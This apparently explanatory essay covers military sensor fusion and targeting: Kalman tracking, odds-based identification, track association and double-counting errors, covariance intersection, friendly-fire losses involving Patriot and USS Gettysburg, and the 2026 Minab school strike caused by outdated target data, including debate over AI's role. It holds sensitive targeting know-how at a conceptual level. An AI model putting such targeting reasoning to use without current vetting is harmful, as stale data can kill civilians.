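If the launcher drives on at ten metres per second, the prediction a minute later is 1,680 metres past the bridge. Its speed is uncertain by perhaps one metre per second, which adds 60 metres of error over the minute. Variances add, so the prediction's variance is 2,000 + 3,600 = 5,600, a typical error of about 75 metres. The drone then reports the launcher at 1,780 metres, again with an error of 50. The weight on the new report is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of both variances, 5,600 / (5,600 + 2,500), or about 0.69. The filter moves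 the estimate 69 per cent of the way from the prediction to the report, to about 1,749 metres, and the error falls to 42 metres.

A full filter would also revise the launcher's speed. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), each drone runs a Kalman-type filter for every object it follows to estimate the object's position and velocity in three dimensions.

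If no report arrives for ten minutes, the same uncertainty about speed grows into an error of 600 metres. The symbol may look the same, so a useful display has to show the size of the error or the age of the last report.

### Combining two identifications

Reports about the track's identity must also be combined, using Bayes' rule in the form of odds. In the earlier example, one report multiplied the odds that a vehicle was a launcher by 18, to 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15 per cent. If a second sensor with the same detection rate (90 per cent) and false-alarm rate (5 per cent) also reports a launcher, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds are multiplied by 18 again, to 324 to 99, or about 77 per cent.

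The factor is 18 only because the two reports are independent. In general, it is the chance that the second report would arrive if the vehicle were a launcher, divided by the chance that it would arrive if the vehicle were something else, both calculated *given that the first report has already arrived*. If the second report just repeats the first, it is certain to arrive either way, so the factor is 1 and the probability that the vehicle is a launcher stays at 15 per cent.

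Most real pairs of sensors lie in between. The first sensor reported 585 vehicles as launchers, of which 90 really were. The table shows how many of the 585 the second sensor confirms. In the middle case, the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false reports, perhaps because timber lorries look like launchers to both.

| Second report | Launchers confirmed | Other vehicles confirmed | Confirmed reports that are right |
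|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Sensor with partly shared errors | 81 | about 248 | 25% |
| Copy of the first report | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Partly shared errors remove most of the gain from adding a second sensor, even when that sensor works normally and takes its own reading of the vehicle. A specification sheet wouldn't show this, because it lists each sensor's error rates separately. Developers have to test the sensors on the same vehicles and count how often both sensors make the same mistake.

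A commander who always waited for a second report would also miss more launchers. Two independent sensors would both report only 81 of the 100, so the commander would miss 19 instead of 10.

### Attaching a report to the wrong track

Before combining reports, the software has to decide which ones belong together. It commonly uses a gate, an area around the predicted position. A report inside the gate may belong to the track, and a report outside it starts a new one. In the Kalman example, the gap between the prediction and a correct report is typically about 90 metres (the square root of 5,600 + 2,500). A gate three times that size, 270 metres, would let in nearly all correct reports.

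It would also let in other vehicles. Suppose the launcher is really at 1,750 metres, trees hide it from the drone, and the drone reports only a lorry following 200 metres behind. The lorry, at 1,550 metres, is 130 metres from the prediction and well inside the gate. The filter accepts the report and moves the launcher's track to about 1,590 metres. The track is now 160 metres from the launcher, yet its stated error is still 42 metres, because the filter calculates that figure from the sensors' specifications and cannot allow for a report about the wrong vehicle.

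The next prediction starts from the wrong place, so the lorry matches it even better. After a few more reports, the symbol labelled "launcher" may be following the lorry. Identifying information can also be assigned to the wrong vehicle. A listening post may locate a missile unit's radio to within a kilometre, but that area may hold a dozen vehicles. If the software attaches the intercept to a bus, there will seem to be good evidence that the bus belongs to the missile unit.

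A smaller gate would keep the lorry out, but it would also reject some correct reports, and each rejected report could start a second track for the same launcher, leading the staff to believe there were two. Long gaps between reports make it harder to choose a gate size. In the example, a gate of three typical errors extends about 1.8 kilometres each way along the road after ten minutes without contact. Software therefore makes more association mistakes where traffic is dense and reports are rare, whatever the quality of the individual sensors.

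### Counting one source twice

Two independent estimates, each accurate to 50 metres, combine to give an error of about 35 metres. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the formula still gives 35, but the real error remains 50. Four copies reduce the stated error to 25 metres without any new observation. Copied reports can also inflate confidence in what an object is. If software treated a copied report as independent, it could display a 77 per cent chance that a vehicle was a launcher when the true chance was 15 per cent. A second copy would raise the displayed figure to 98 per cent.

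Overconfidence then makes the track harder to correct. A new report with a correctly stated error of 50 metres should count as much as an old estimate whose true error is also 50 metres. If four copies have reduced the old estimate's stated error to 25 metres, the new report gets only one-fifth of the weight. The gate also shrinks, so the software may reject the new report.

Copies are easy to make by accident. For example, one headquarters merges a drone's report into a track and sends the track to a second headquarters, which has also received the original report. If the second headquarters combines the two and sends the result back, the first may mistake its own information for outside confirmation. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* lists relayed information among the reasons estimates from different robots are related, along with overlapping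 observations, shared starting assumptions and shared models of how objects move. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that independence routinely fails in groups of cooperating machines.

Good provenance records would prevent the simplest double counting, because software can recognise and ignore a copy if every report keeps an identifying number through each merger. But these numbers can't be used to detect shared assumptions. Two recognition models trained on the same desert images may both mistake the same lorry for a launcher. The record would correctly list two models and two sensors, so the mistake could look independently confirmed.

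### Jamming, decoys and other common causes

Suppose a radar and a radio link each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. If every failure comes from a jammer that disrupts both, they fail together one time in ten, and a staff that counted on one as the backup for the other would lose both ten times as often as it planned for.

Jamming can remove reports, which leaves a visible gap, or make them less accurate. If the filter keeps using the sensor's normal error figure, it gives the degraded reports too much weight. Interference with satellite navigation can be worse, because it can shift the reported position of every unit that relies on the same signal. These reports may still agree closely with each other, so their agreement doesn't show that the positions are correct.

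A decoy instead affects identification, by raising the chance that a sensor will report a launcher where there is none. If a decoy produced launcher reports from two sensors as often as a real launcher does, neither report would help to distinguish the decoy from a launcher, and the factor of 18 in the example would drop to 1 for both reports. NATO aircrews encountered decoys in Kosovo in 1999.

The obvious defence is to combine sensors with different weaknesses. The US Air Force Research Laboratory tested this for image recognition, according to an undated account of its fusion work. Using synthetic images, researchers combined a visible and near-infrared sensor with a mid-wave infrared sensor. The combination did better than a single sensor in several lighting conditions. The mid-wave infrared sensor made up for the other sensor's poor results at night, and the visible and near-infrared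 sensor helped in the early morning, when targets blended into the background in mid-wave infrared.

In a related experiment, the software did badly in lighting that was missing from its training data, but adding a few examples from every condition improved it a great deal. The laboratory also reports that fusing different kinds of sensor reduces false alarms from decoys. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these results, so the size of the effects is unclear. Synthetic images are also a weak guide to how the sensors would perform against an enemy who knows which sensors are in use.

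### Covariance intersection

Software can combine two estimates with a guarantee of not underestimating the error, even when nobody knows how far the estimates depend on each other. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, call methods that do this "conservative". The best-known one is covariance intersection.

A covariance matrix, *P*, extends the idea of variance to several directions. One can picture it as an ellipse around the estimated position, long in the direction where the error is large. The ordinary rule for independent estimates adds the two inverse matrices in full. Covariance intersection adds only a share of each, and the shares sum to one:

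*P*⁻¹ = *w* *P*₁⁻¹ + (1 − *w*) *P*₂⁻¹, with *w* between 0 and 1.

The software chooses the *w* that minimizes the combined error. Because the shares sum to one, two copies of an estimate count as one.

Covariance intersection gives a less precise result than the ordinary rule. Along a single line, such as a road, it returns the better of the two estimates. In two dimensions it can improve on both, if each is accurate in the direction where the other is poor. Suppose one sensor has an error of 100 metres from east to west and 20 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an error of 28 metres in each direction, compared with 20 under the ordinary rule.

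| Estimates combined | Error if they are independent | Error under covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m and 50 m | 35 m | 50 m |
| 100 m and 50 m | 45 m | 50 m |
| 100 × 20 m and 20 × 100 m | 20 × 20 m | 28 × 28 m |

If the estimates really were independent, covariance intersection discards useful information, and the loss can be considerable. Its error bound was very conservative in one numerical example from *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016). The paper proposes a less cautious rule that is equivalent to the best fusion under some worst-case correlation. Another variant splits each estimate into a part that depends on the other source and a part that does not. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) argues that nobody can identify the independent part of a track. This objection is serious when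 the track has already passed through several headquarters.

Covariance intersection also protects only against unknown dependence between the estimates. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that the guarantee holds if neither original estimate understates its error. A jammed sensor that reports an error of 50 metres when the real error is 500 breaks that condition, and so does a track that has switched from its target to a lorry.

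A commander's choice of rule depends on how the estimate will be used. Overstating the error may mean sending a drone back for another look, while understating it may mean sending a missile to the wrong side of the road. The cautious rule therefore suits attacks better than searches. The same reasoning applies to identity, where the cautious course is to count two reports of unknown origin as one and leave the launcher at 15 per cent until someone establishes that the reports are separate.

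### Air combat with and without Link 16

A shared picture can still help a great deal in combat. The best large body of evidence comes from Link 16, a data link that automatically passes the positions and identities of aircraft between fighters, ships and command posts. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16. Gonzales and colleagues analysed the results for RAND, a US research organisation, in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005).

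The comparison covered more than 12,000 training sorties. The fights ranged from two F-15s against two opponents to eight against sixteen, and a radar aircraft supported the F-15s in all of them. The opposing aircraft's capability stayed the same throughout. The table gives the number of opposing aircraft "shot down" for each F-15 lost.

| Conditions | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
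| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

Link 16 raised the ratio about 2.6 times both by day and by night. RAND attributes this partly to how slowly people can describe a moving picture aloud. A controller on a voice channel could pass about three track updates every ten seconds, and each pilot had to build a mental map from the words while listening for the next ones. RAND treated any voice report more than ten seconds old as useless, which is reasonable because a jet may fly more than two kilometres in that time. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each able to carry one track, and it displays the tracks on a screen.

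To trace the effect, RAND modelled the opening of one fight between four F-15s and four opponents. It scored the information available to each aircraft from 0 to 1 for completeness, identity, position and velocity. Information from the aircraft's own sensors had an average score of 0.28 in both the voice and Link 16 groups. After sharing, the score was 0.40 with voice and 0.91 with Link 16. Pilots said the time saved with Link 16 let them try better tactics. For instance, a wingman could attack instead of keeping watch for opponents who might appear from an unknown direction.

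The sample is large and the effect is strong, so it is hard to doubt that Link 16 helped in these exercises. There is much less evidence for why it helped. RAND had no data on the pilots' individual decisions. It formally interviewed two pilots and discussed its findings with four others. Its model assumed that 30 per cent of voice data would be lost but that all Link 16 data would get through. RAND scored decision quality using its own judgement of which tactics each level of awareness would support.

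More importantly for fusion, the kill ratios do not measure how often a shared error led a pilot to attack the wrong aircraft. RAND acknowledged that its framework measured how much information people shared and should also have considered its accuracy, but said that accuracy played no role in the air combat case. The study is therefore good evidence that a shared picture helps when the link works and the tracks are right.

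### The Patriot losses of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both of its crew. Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar and missiles against aircraft and incoming missiles. Early in April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A US jet also fired on a Patriot radar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

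The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The software had classified the Tornado by its flight profile and other features. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent to base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

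The software also used the lack of a reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries automatically. The battery's equipment for the encrypted query, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado didn't answer. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. It also counted as a contributory factor the battery's failure to load the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. But Mode 1 would not have helped if a power failure had disabled both modes.

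Information from other units might have saved the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, relayed through a neighbouring battery. They had no direct data link and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise that the Tornado was a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

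The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little emphasis on identifying false alarms. They fired, in compliance with the rules of engagement for self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also listed the rules, the aircraft's routing and misleading instructions to aircrew among the contributory factors.

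In *Patriot System Performance*, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance throughout the war. It judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none caused damage or deaths. The board also identified three shortfalls related to the losses of friendly aircraft.

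Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The more often friendly aircraft fail to answer, the weaker a missing reply is as evidence of a missile. Silence multiplies the odds of a missile by about 100 if one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to answer, but by only ten if one in ten does. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With starting odds like those, even a factor of 100 would leave a silent object far more likely to be friendly. The flight profile should have added evidence, but the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado, so a match could not add much.

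The board also found that the different air-defence systems did not share a common picture. Patriot, radar aircraft and warships lacked the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, and a battery could be "very much alone". People had tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. The third shortfall was Patriot's largely automatic operation, which was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more control for operators, a repaired Mode 4, better sharing of the air picture and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

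The board estimated that, with up to 60 Patriot units and 41,000 sorties, a unit might have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if only one observation in a million led to a fatal mistake, a few million observations would produce a few losses. The board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary, there is often too little data to establish the exact causes. But the British inquiry, which had access to the Tornado's recorder and wreckage and to witness statements, reached very similar conclusions about the weak IFF, the isolated battery and the crews' training.

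### A shared network that did not prevent a loss

The Patriot battery lacked a data link. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had one, but in December 2024 it still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ship's carrier group with drones and missiles. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived.

Link 16 had been failing for weeks. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. on the evening of the incident, and the cruiser fired at about 11.25 p.m. Observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's system labelled the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly", and the crew then took them for anti-ship missiles. The Navy's investigators found that the crew wrongly believed Link 16 and IFF were both working properly.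 A missing friendly reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the receiving equipment is faulty, but the crew did not know about the fault and so could not allow for it.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of intermittent IFF faults. One was a failure to match IFF replies with the tracks in CEC, a network that merges radar data from several ships and aircraft. This association error is particularly dangerous because the aircraft may identify itself correctly while its reply never reaches the right track. At the same time, the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar problems. A senior officer said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the warships'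 combat system.

The technical failures explain only part of what happened. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available on the ship, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and a lack of cohesion in the group, and does not mention the equipment in its summary. The longer investigation supports the view that both equipment and teamwork contributed, because faulty equipment removed several ways of recognising the jets and poor teamwork prevented good use of the rest.

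US aircraft have been lost to friendly fire since then, but the causes are less clear. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced in March that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, but the US military did not confirm this. On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that a full investigation is under way. Neither case can count as evidence for or against fusion until investigators publish what the crews' displays showed and which links were working.

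## What happens when stored target intelligence is out of date

Buildings don't move, so the record of one can look reliable for decades, even after a barracks has become a clinic. With a mobile launcher, everyone at a headquarters knows the last position is doubtful once they have lost sight of it for an hour. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, that US records still classified as part of a naval base.

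### How a building becomes a target

The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the main US target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Its planned replacement, the more automated MARS, is years behind schedule.

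An entry starts when analysts conclude from satellite images, intercepts or other reports that a site has a military use. They record its coordinates and a code for its type, such as a naval headquarters or an ammunition store. In the Minab case, the DIA's "target coding" labeled the building a military site, and Central Command later received that label, according to press reports cited in MEAWW's *US missile hit Iranian elementary school due to outdated intelligence*.

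Central Command maintains a target list that has grown over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said that a site known to be a school would have come off the list. But if an outdated entry still describes a school as a "naval headquarters", a lawyer reading it will assess whether it is legal to attack a naval headquarters.

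US doctrine separates validating a target, which means checking whether a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law, from vetting it, which means checking whether the intelligence about it is correct. The Decoder describes vetting as optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

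The DIA assigns analysts to maintain the entries, so anyone elsewhere who notices a change has to tell them. The process for doing this is unclear even to Congress. In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review follows.

### How a correct entry goes out of date

An entry that is accurate when an analyst writes it can become wrong later if the building's use changes. If a share *r* of listed buildings changes use each year, the share of entries still correct after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table applies this formula to 1,000 entries, using invented rates of change.

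| Years since the newest evidence | Wrong entries if 1% change use each year | Wrong entries if 3% change use each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 49 | 141 |
| 10 | 96 | 263 |
| 20 | 182 | 456 |

The Decoder reports that some US target data for Syria were ten or twenty years old in the mid-2010s. It also reports that in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the target database.

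A review can reveal that a target has changed only if the reviewer looks at evidence collected after the change. A reviewer who checks an entry in 2025 against an image from 2015 will confirm only what was true in 2015, but the entry will then carry a 2025 review date. The date of the newest evidence is therefore more informative than the date of the last review, and a planner needs to see both.

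Public accounts of the US databases give no fixed interval between reviews, and a single interval would suit few sites. A runway rarely changes use, but an office block on the edge of a base might. If 1 per cent of entries changed each year, reviewing every entry once in ten years would leave about 5 per cent of them wrong at any given time, and reviewing them yearly would leave about 0.5 per cent. Yearly reviews would take ten times as much work, which is hard to justify for every pier and radar mast. It makes more sense to review first the entries where a mistake is both likely and deadly, which are generally buildings in towns.

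When reports on a vehicle stop arriving, a Kalman filter increases the stated error of the vehicle's position. But a building's code, such as "naval headquarters", usually stays the same until someone edits it, and nothing shows that it is less certain now than it was a decade ago.

### Why software repeats the error

Software that reads a target database starts from the recorded type and coordinates of each site. If a site is recorded as a naval headquarters, the software can rank it and choose a weapon correctly for that type of target without checking whether the headquarters is still there.

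A new satellite image doesn't help either if the software only checks that a building stands at the listed position, because a school would pass that check as easily as a barracks. In the terms used earlier for combining reports, passing the check multiplies the odds that the building is still a barracks by 1, which leaves them unchanged. The software has to look for evidence that is more likely if the building's use has changed than if it hasn't.

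Suppose a target database lists a building as military, the newest evidence for that entry is ten years old, and 1 per cent of such buildings are converted to non-military use each year. The odds that this building has been converted are about 1 to 9. A new image then shows a fence separating the building from the rest of the base, with a separate gate to the street. If four in five converted buildings have such a fence, but only one in twenty unconverted ones does, the fence multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The odds are now about 16 to 9, or about a 64 per cent chance that the building is no longer military.

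A planner who took the entry as current might put the starting odds of a change at 1 to 999. The same fence would then raise the chance of a change to only 1.6 per cent, and the planner could easily explain the fence away as extra security. These figures are also invented. An older entry is more likely to be wrong, so a small visible change should be taken more seriously.

### Minab before the strike

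Satellite images from 2013 show the future school and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on a CNN investigation. The building's military label was therefore probably right at first. Officials briefed on the inquiry said the building had not always been a school, and Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* notes that the school's exact opening date is unclear.

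In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's account of Bloomberg's June report. *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (LampLighter, 2026) reproduces an excerpt of the Bloomberg report that attributes the finding to people familiar with the investigation. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database.

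Reviewers looked at the building several more times after that without updating its entry. Kaine complains in his letter that they kept revalidating the school as a military target. Public information about the school was easy to find. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents its colourful website and years of online activity, and the school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

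Press accounts differ on how old the evidence was. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, while CNN's sources said some of the target information, including the information on the school, was a decade old. Both may be right, in which case the planners had an image from about 2019 that already showed the fence, attached to a classification from before the fence existed. That image would have been enough to raise suspicion without a new satellite pass.

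CNN's sources also said that Pentagon leaders were pressing officers to supply targets quickly in the last weeks before the war. According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), an account of the CNN report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, analysts used the limited time to update "high-level" targets first, meaning mobile threats such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many "low-level" entries unchanged, including the one for the school.

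That order is defensible for protecting US forces, since a launcher can fire back and moves every few hours, but it does little to prevent mistaken strikes. A low-level building in a town poses no threat if planners leave it alone, but there may be children inside.

Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that planners had to update the information on targets in Iran before using it. Common Dreams quotes CNN as reporting that these targets "needed to be re-vetted". Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites two anonymous sources who said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this decision contributed directly to the attack on the school. The Pentagon has not published its own version. If the sources are right, the military knew the databases were out of date, which is a different failure from an unnoticed error.

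A separate no-strike list is supposed to protect schools, hospitals and similar sites. The Associated Press's *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) reported that this list was known to be out of date and that work to update it had stopped. Central Command disputes reports about cuts to the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

### The strike and the death toll

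On the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and a pharmacy next to it. Weapons experts identified the missile in a video as a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile that neither Israel nor Iran possesses. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on a US target list and that an intelligence error in the list probably caused the strike. The missiles seem to have hit their intended target.

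Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded, in an assessment last updated on 8 October. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, a total of 182. Most other figures lie in between, such as the "at least 165" in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Counts of children killed range from at least 123, in Bloomberg's September investigation, to the Iranian figure of 168. Airwars and Bloomberg give minimums, so the higher Iranian figures do not contradict them.

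### The inquiry

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. On 4 March the Pentagon showed reporters a map of its strikes in Iran that included a marker at Minab's location. President Trump nevertheless suggested at one point that Iran was responsible. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States had carried out the strike, possibly because of outdated targeting data. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation.

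A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted the findings in April. Central Command has held them since. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July an official explained the delay to Cohen, saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

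The military also had not completed its usual three-stage assessment of the strike. The first two stages, which establish what the weapon hit and how badly, were complete within a week. In the third, DIA analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said this review almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace the review and that both could not run at once, though the sources thought they could. The sources added that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid further mistakes.

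In July, Trump said of the Minab school report, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). No release had been reported by early December. The public still relies on anonymous officials, satellite images and the school's own online traces for what it knows about the causes.

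### What part AI played

People suspected AI within days, because Maven had helped to select targets for the first day and included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, rejected this in March and blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list over the years. They said that AI in targeting mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, while the compound in Minab was a fixed site that the military had identified long before. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reported that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

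Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Software that ran such a search on every target might well have found the school, but that doesn't show how well Maven worked, because there is no public evidence that anyone had set it up to run those searches.

In a less favourable account that appeared in September, officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Erfan's headline overstates the role of AI, which was one of several causes the officials listed. The officials said staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale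 data. Palantir has said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Nobody has produced evidence that software gave the building its military code, and the code appears to be older than Maven. The September account is about how people later used that code. An analyst who believes the platform checks the age of its data has less reason to check it, even if the platform was never built to do this. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports a similar view from former officials, who said that AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed while people may have been unable to keep up.

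The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If staff were wrong to expect a warning about old data, it is odd that the databases contained one. Perhaps the warnings appeared in MIDB and MARS but not on the Maven screen. Or commanders may have seen and dismissed them, and the staff below took the silence that followed as approval. The New Arab reports that the alerts were in the Pentagon's "target-development platform" but does not name the platform. Investigators could determine which explanation is right from records of what each user's screen displayed. The answer matters because the first explanation points to a software fault and the second to a decision by commanders.

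Palantir's defence is sound on the classification, since the DIA maintains the databases. But it leaves open whether the platform should have displayed the age of the evidence next to each target, because a supplier can show a record's date without being responsible for its contents.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

A similar mistake happened long before Maven. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the intended target, a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July.

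A CIA officer had the target agency's street address but not its position on a map. The officer estimated the position from house numbers on parallel streets, but the result was the embassy's location. A check against lists of protected sites missed the error because the embassy had moved in 1996 and none of the databases that officers consulted had its new location.

Several headquarters then reviewed the target. In its explanation to the Chinese government, the State Department called this process circular because the reviewers compared the target data with database entries based on the same original work. Each review made the target look better supported without adding evidence, as copied reports do in a fused track. One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues before the attack, but it went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

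The Belgrade strike shows that an outdated database and a doubt that wasn't passed on are enough to cause such a strike without any AI. It can't show that AI was irrelevant in Minab, where planners were preparing far more targets at once. The errors also differed, because the coordinates in Belgrade were wrong for the intended target, while those in Minab were right for a building whose use had changed. Satellite images were little help in Belgrade, since the embassy looked like an ordinary office building from above, but a current list of diplomatic addresses would have been enough to reveal the error.

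Tenet told the committee that database upkeep had suffered because the workforce was spread thin, and that the agencies would now update their records of protected sites faster. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, described a similar staffing problem to Bloomberg 27 years later, according to The Decoder. He said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

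### Checks that could have caught the errors

The strike on Minab required several failures in a row, and a different check could have caught each one.

| Error | Check that could have caught it | Who or what performs it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reviewers missed the fence and the new entrance | Comparing old and new satellite images | Software for all sites, then an analyst | A fence alone does not prove a change of use |
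| The building's code stayed military | Searching maps, listings and websites | Software, then someone who reads Persian | Public information may be false or missing |
| The 2019 note never reached the database | Linking the tools, so that a doubt suspends the target | Software, then the assigned analyst | Many trivial doubts could swamp the analysts |
| Reviewers repeatedly confirmed the entry | Requiring evidence newer than the last review | Database rule | Reviewers may attach a new image without studying it |
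| Commanders bypassed the warnings | Blocking the target until someone updates it | Database rule and a commander | A commander may still override the block |

Computer vision software for comparing images already existed. According to Albergotti, people usually review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can send a suspicious one for comparison. But someone has to notice an anomaly first, and reviewers who see only a recent picture can't tell that the fence and the separate entrance are new. The software was therefore available mainly for sites where a person already suspected a problem. Running it on every target would take computing time and produce some false alarms, but these drawbacks seem small.

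The same goes for searching public sources. Some targeting experts quoted in Bloomberg's June report hope that software will automatically compare target entries with services such as Google Maps and that people will review whatever it flags. Take the 1,000 ten-year-old entries from the first table, of which 96 are wrong. If the comparison flags 80 per cent of the wrong entries and 5 per cent of the correct ones, analysts receive 77 real problems and 45 false alarms. If each flag takes an hour to review, fifteen analysts could finish in about a day. The comparison would still miss 19 wrong entries, so it can't replace vetting. People also have to review the flags, because an enemy who knew that the software deleted schools automatically could label a barracks as a school.

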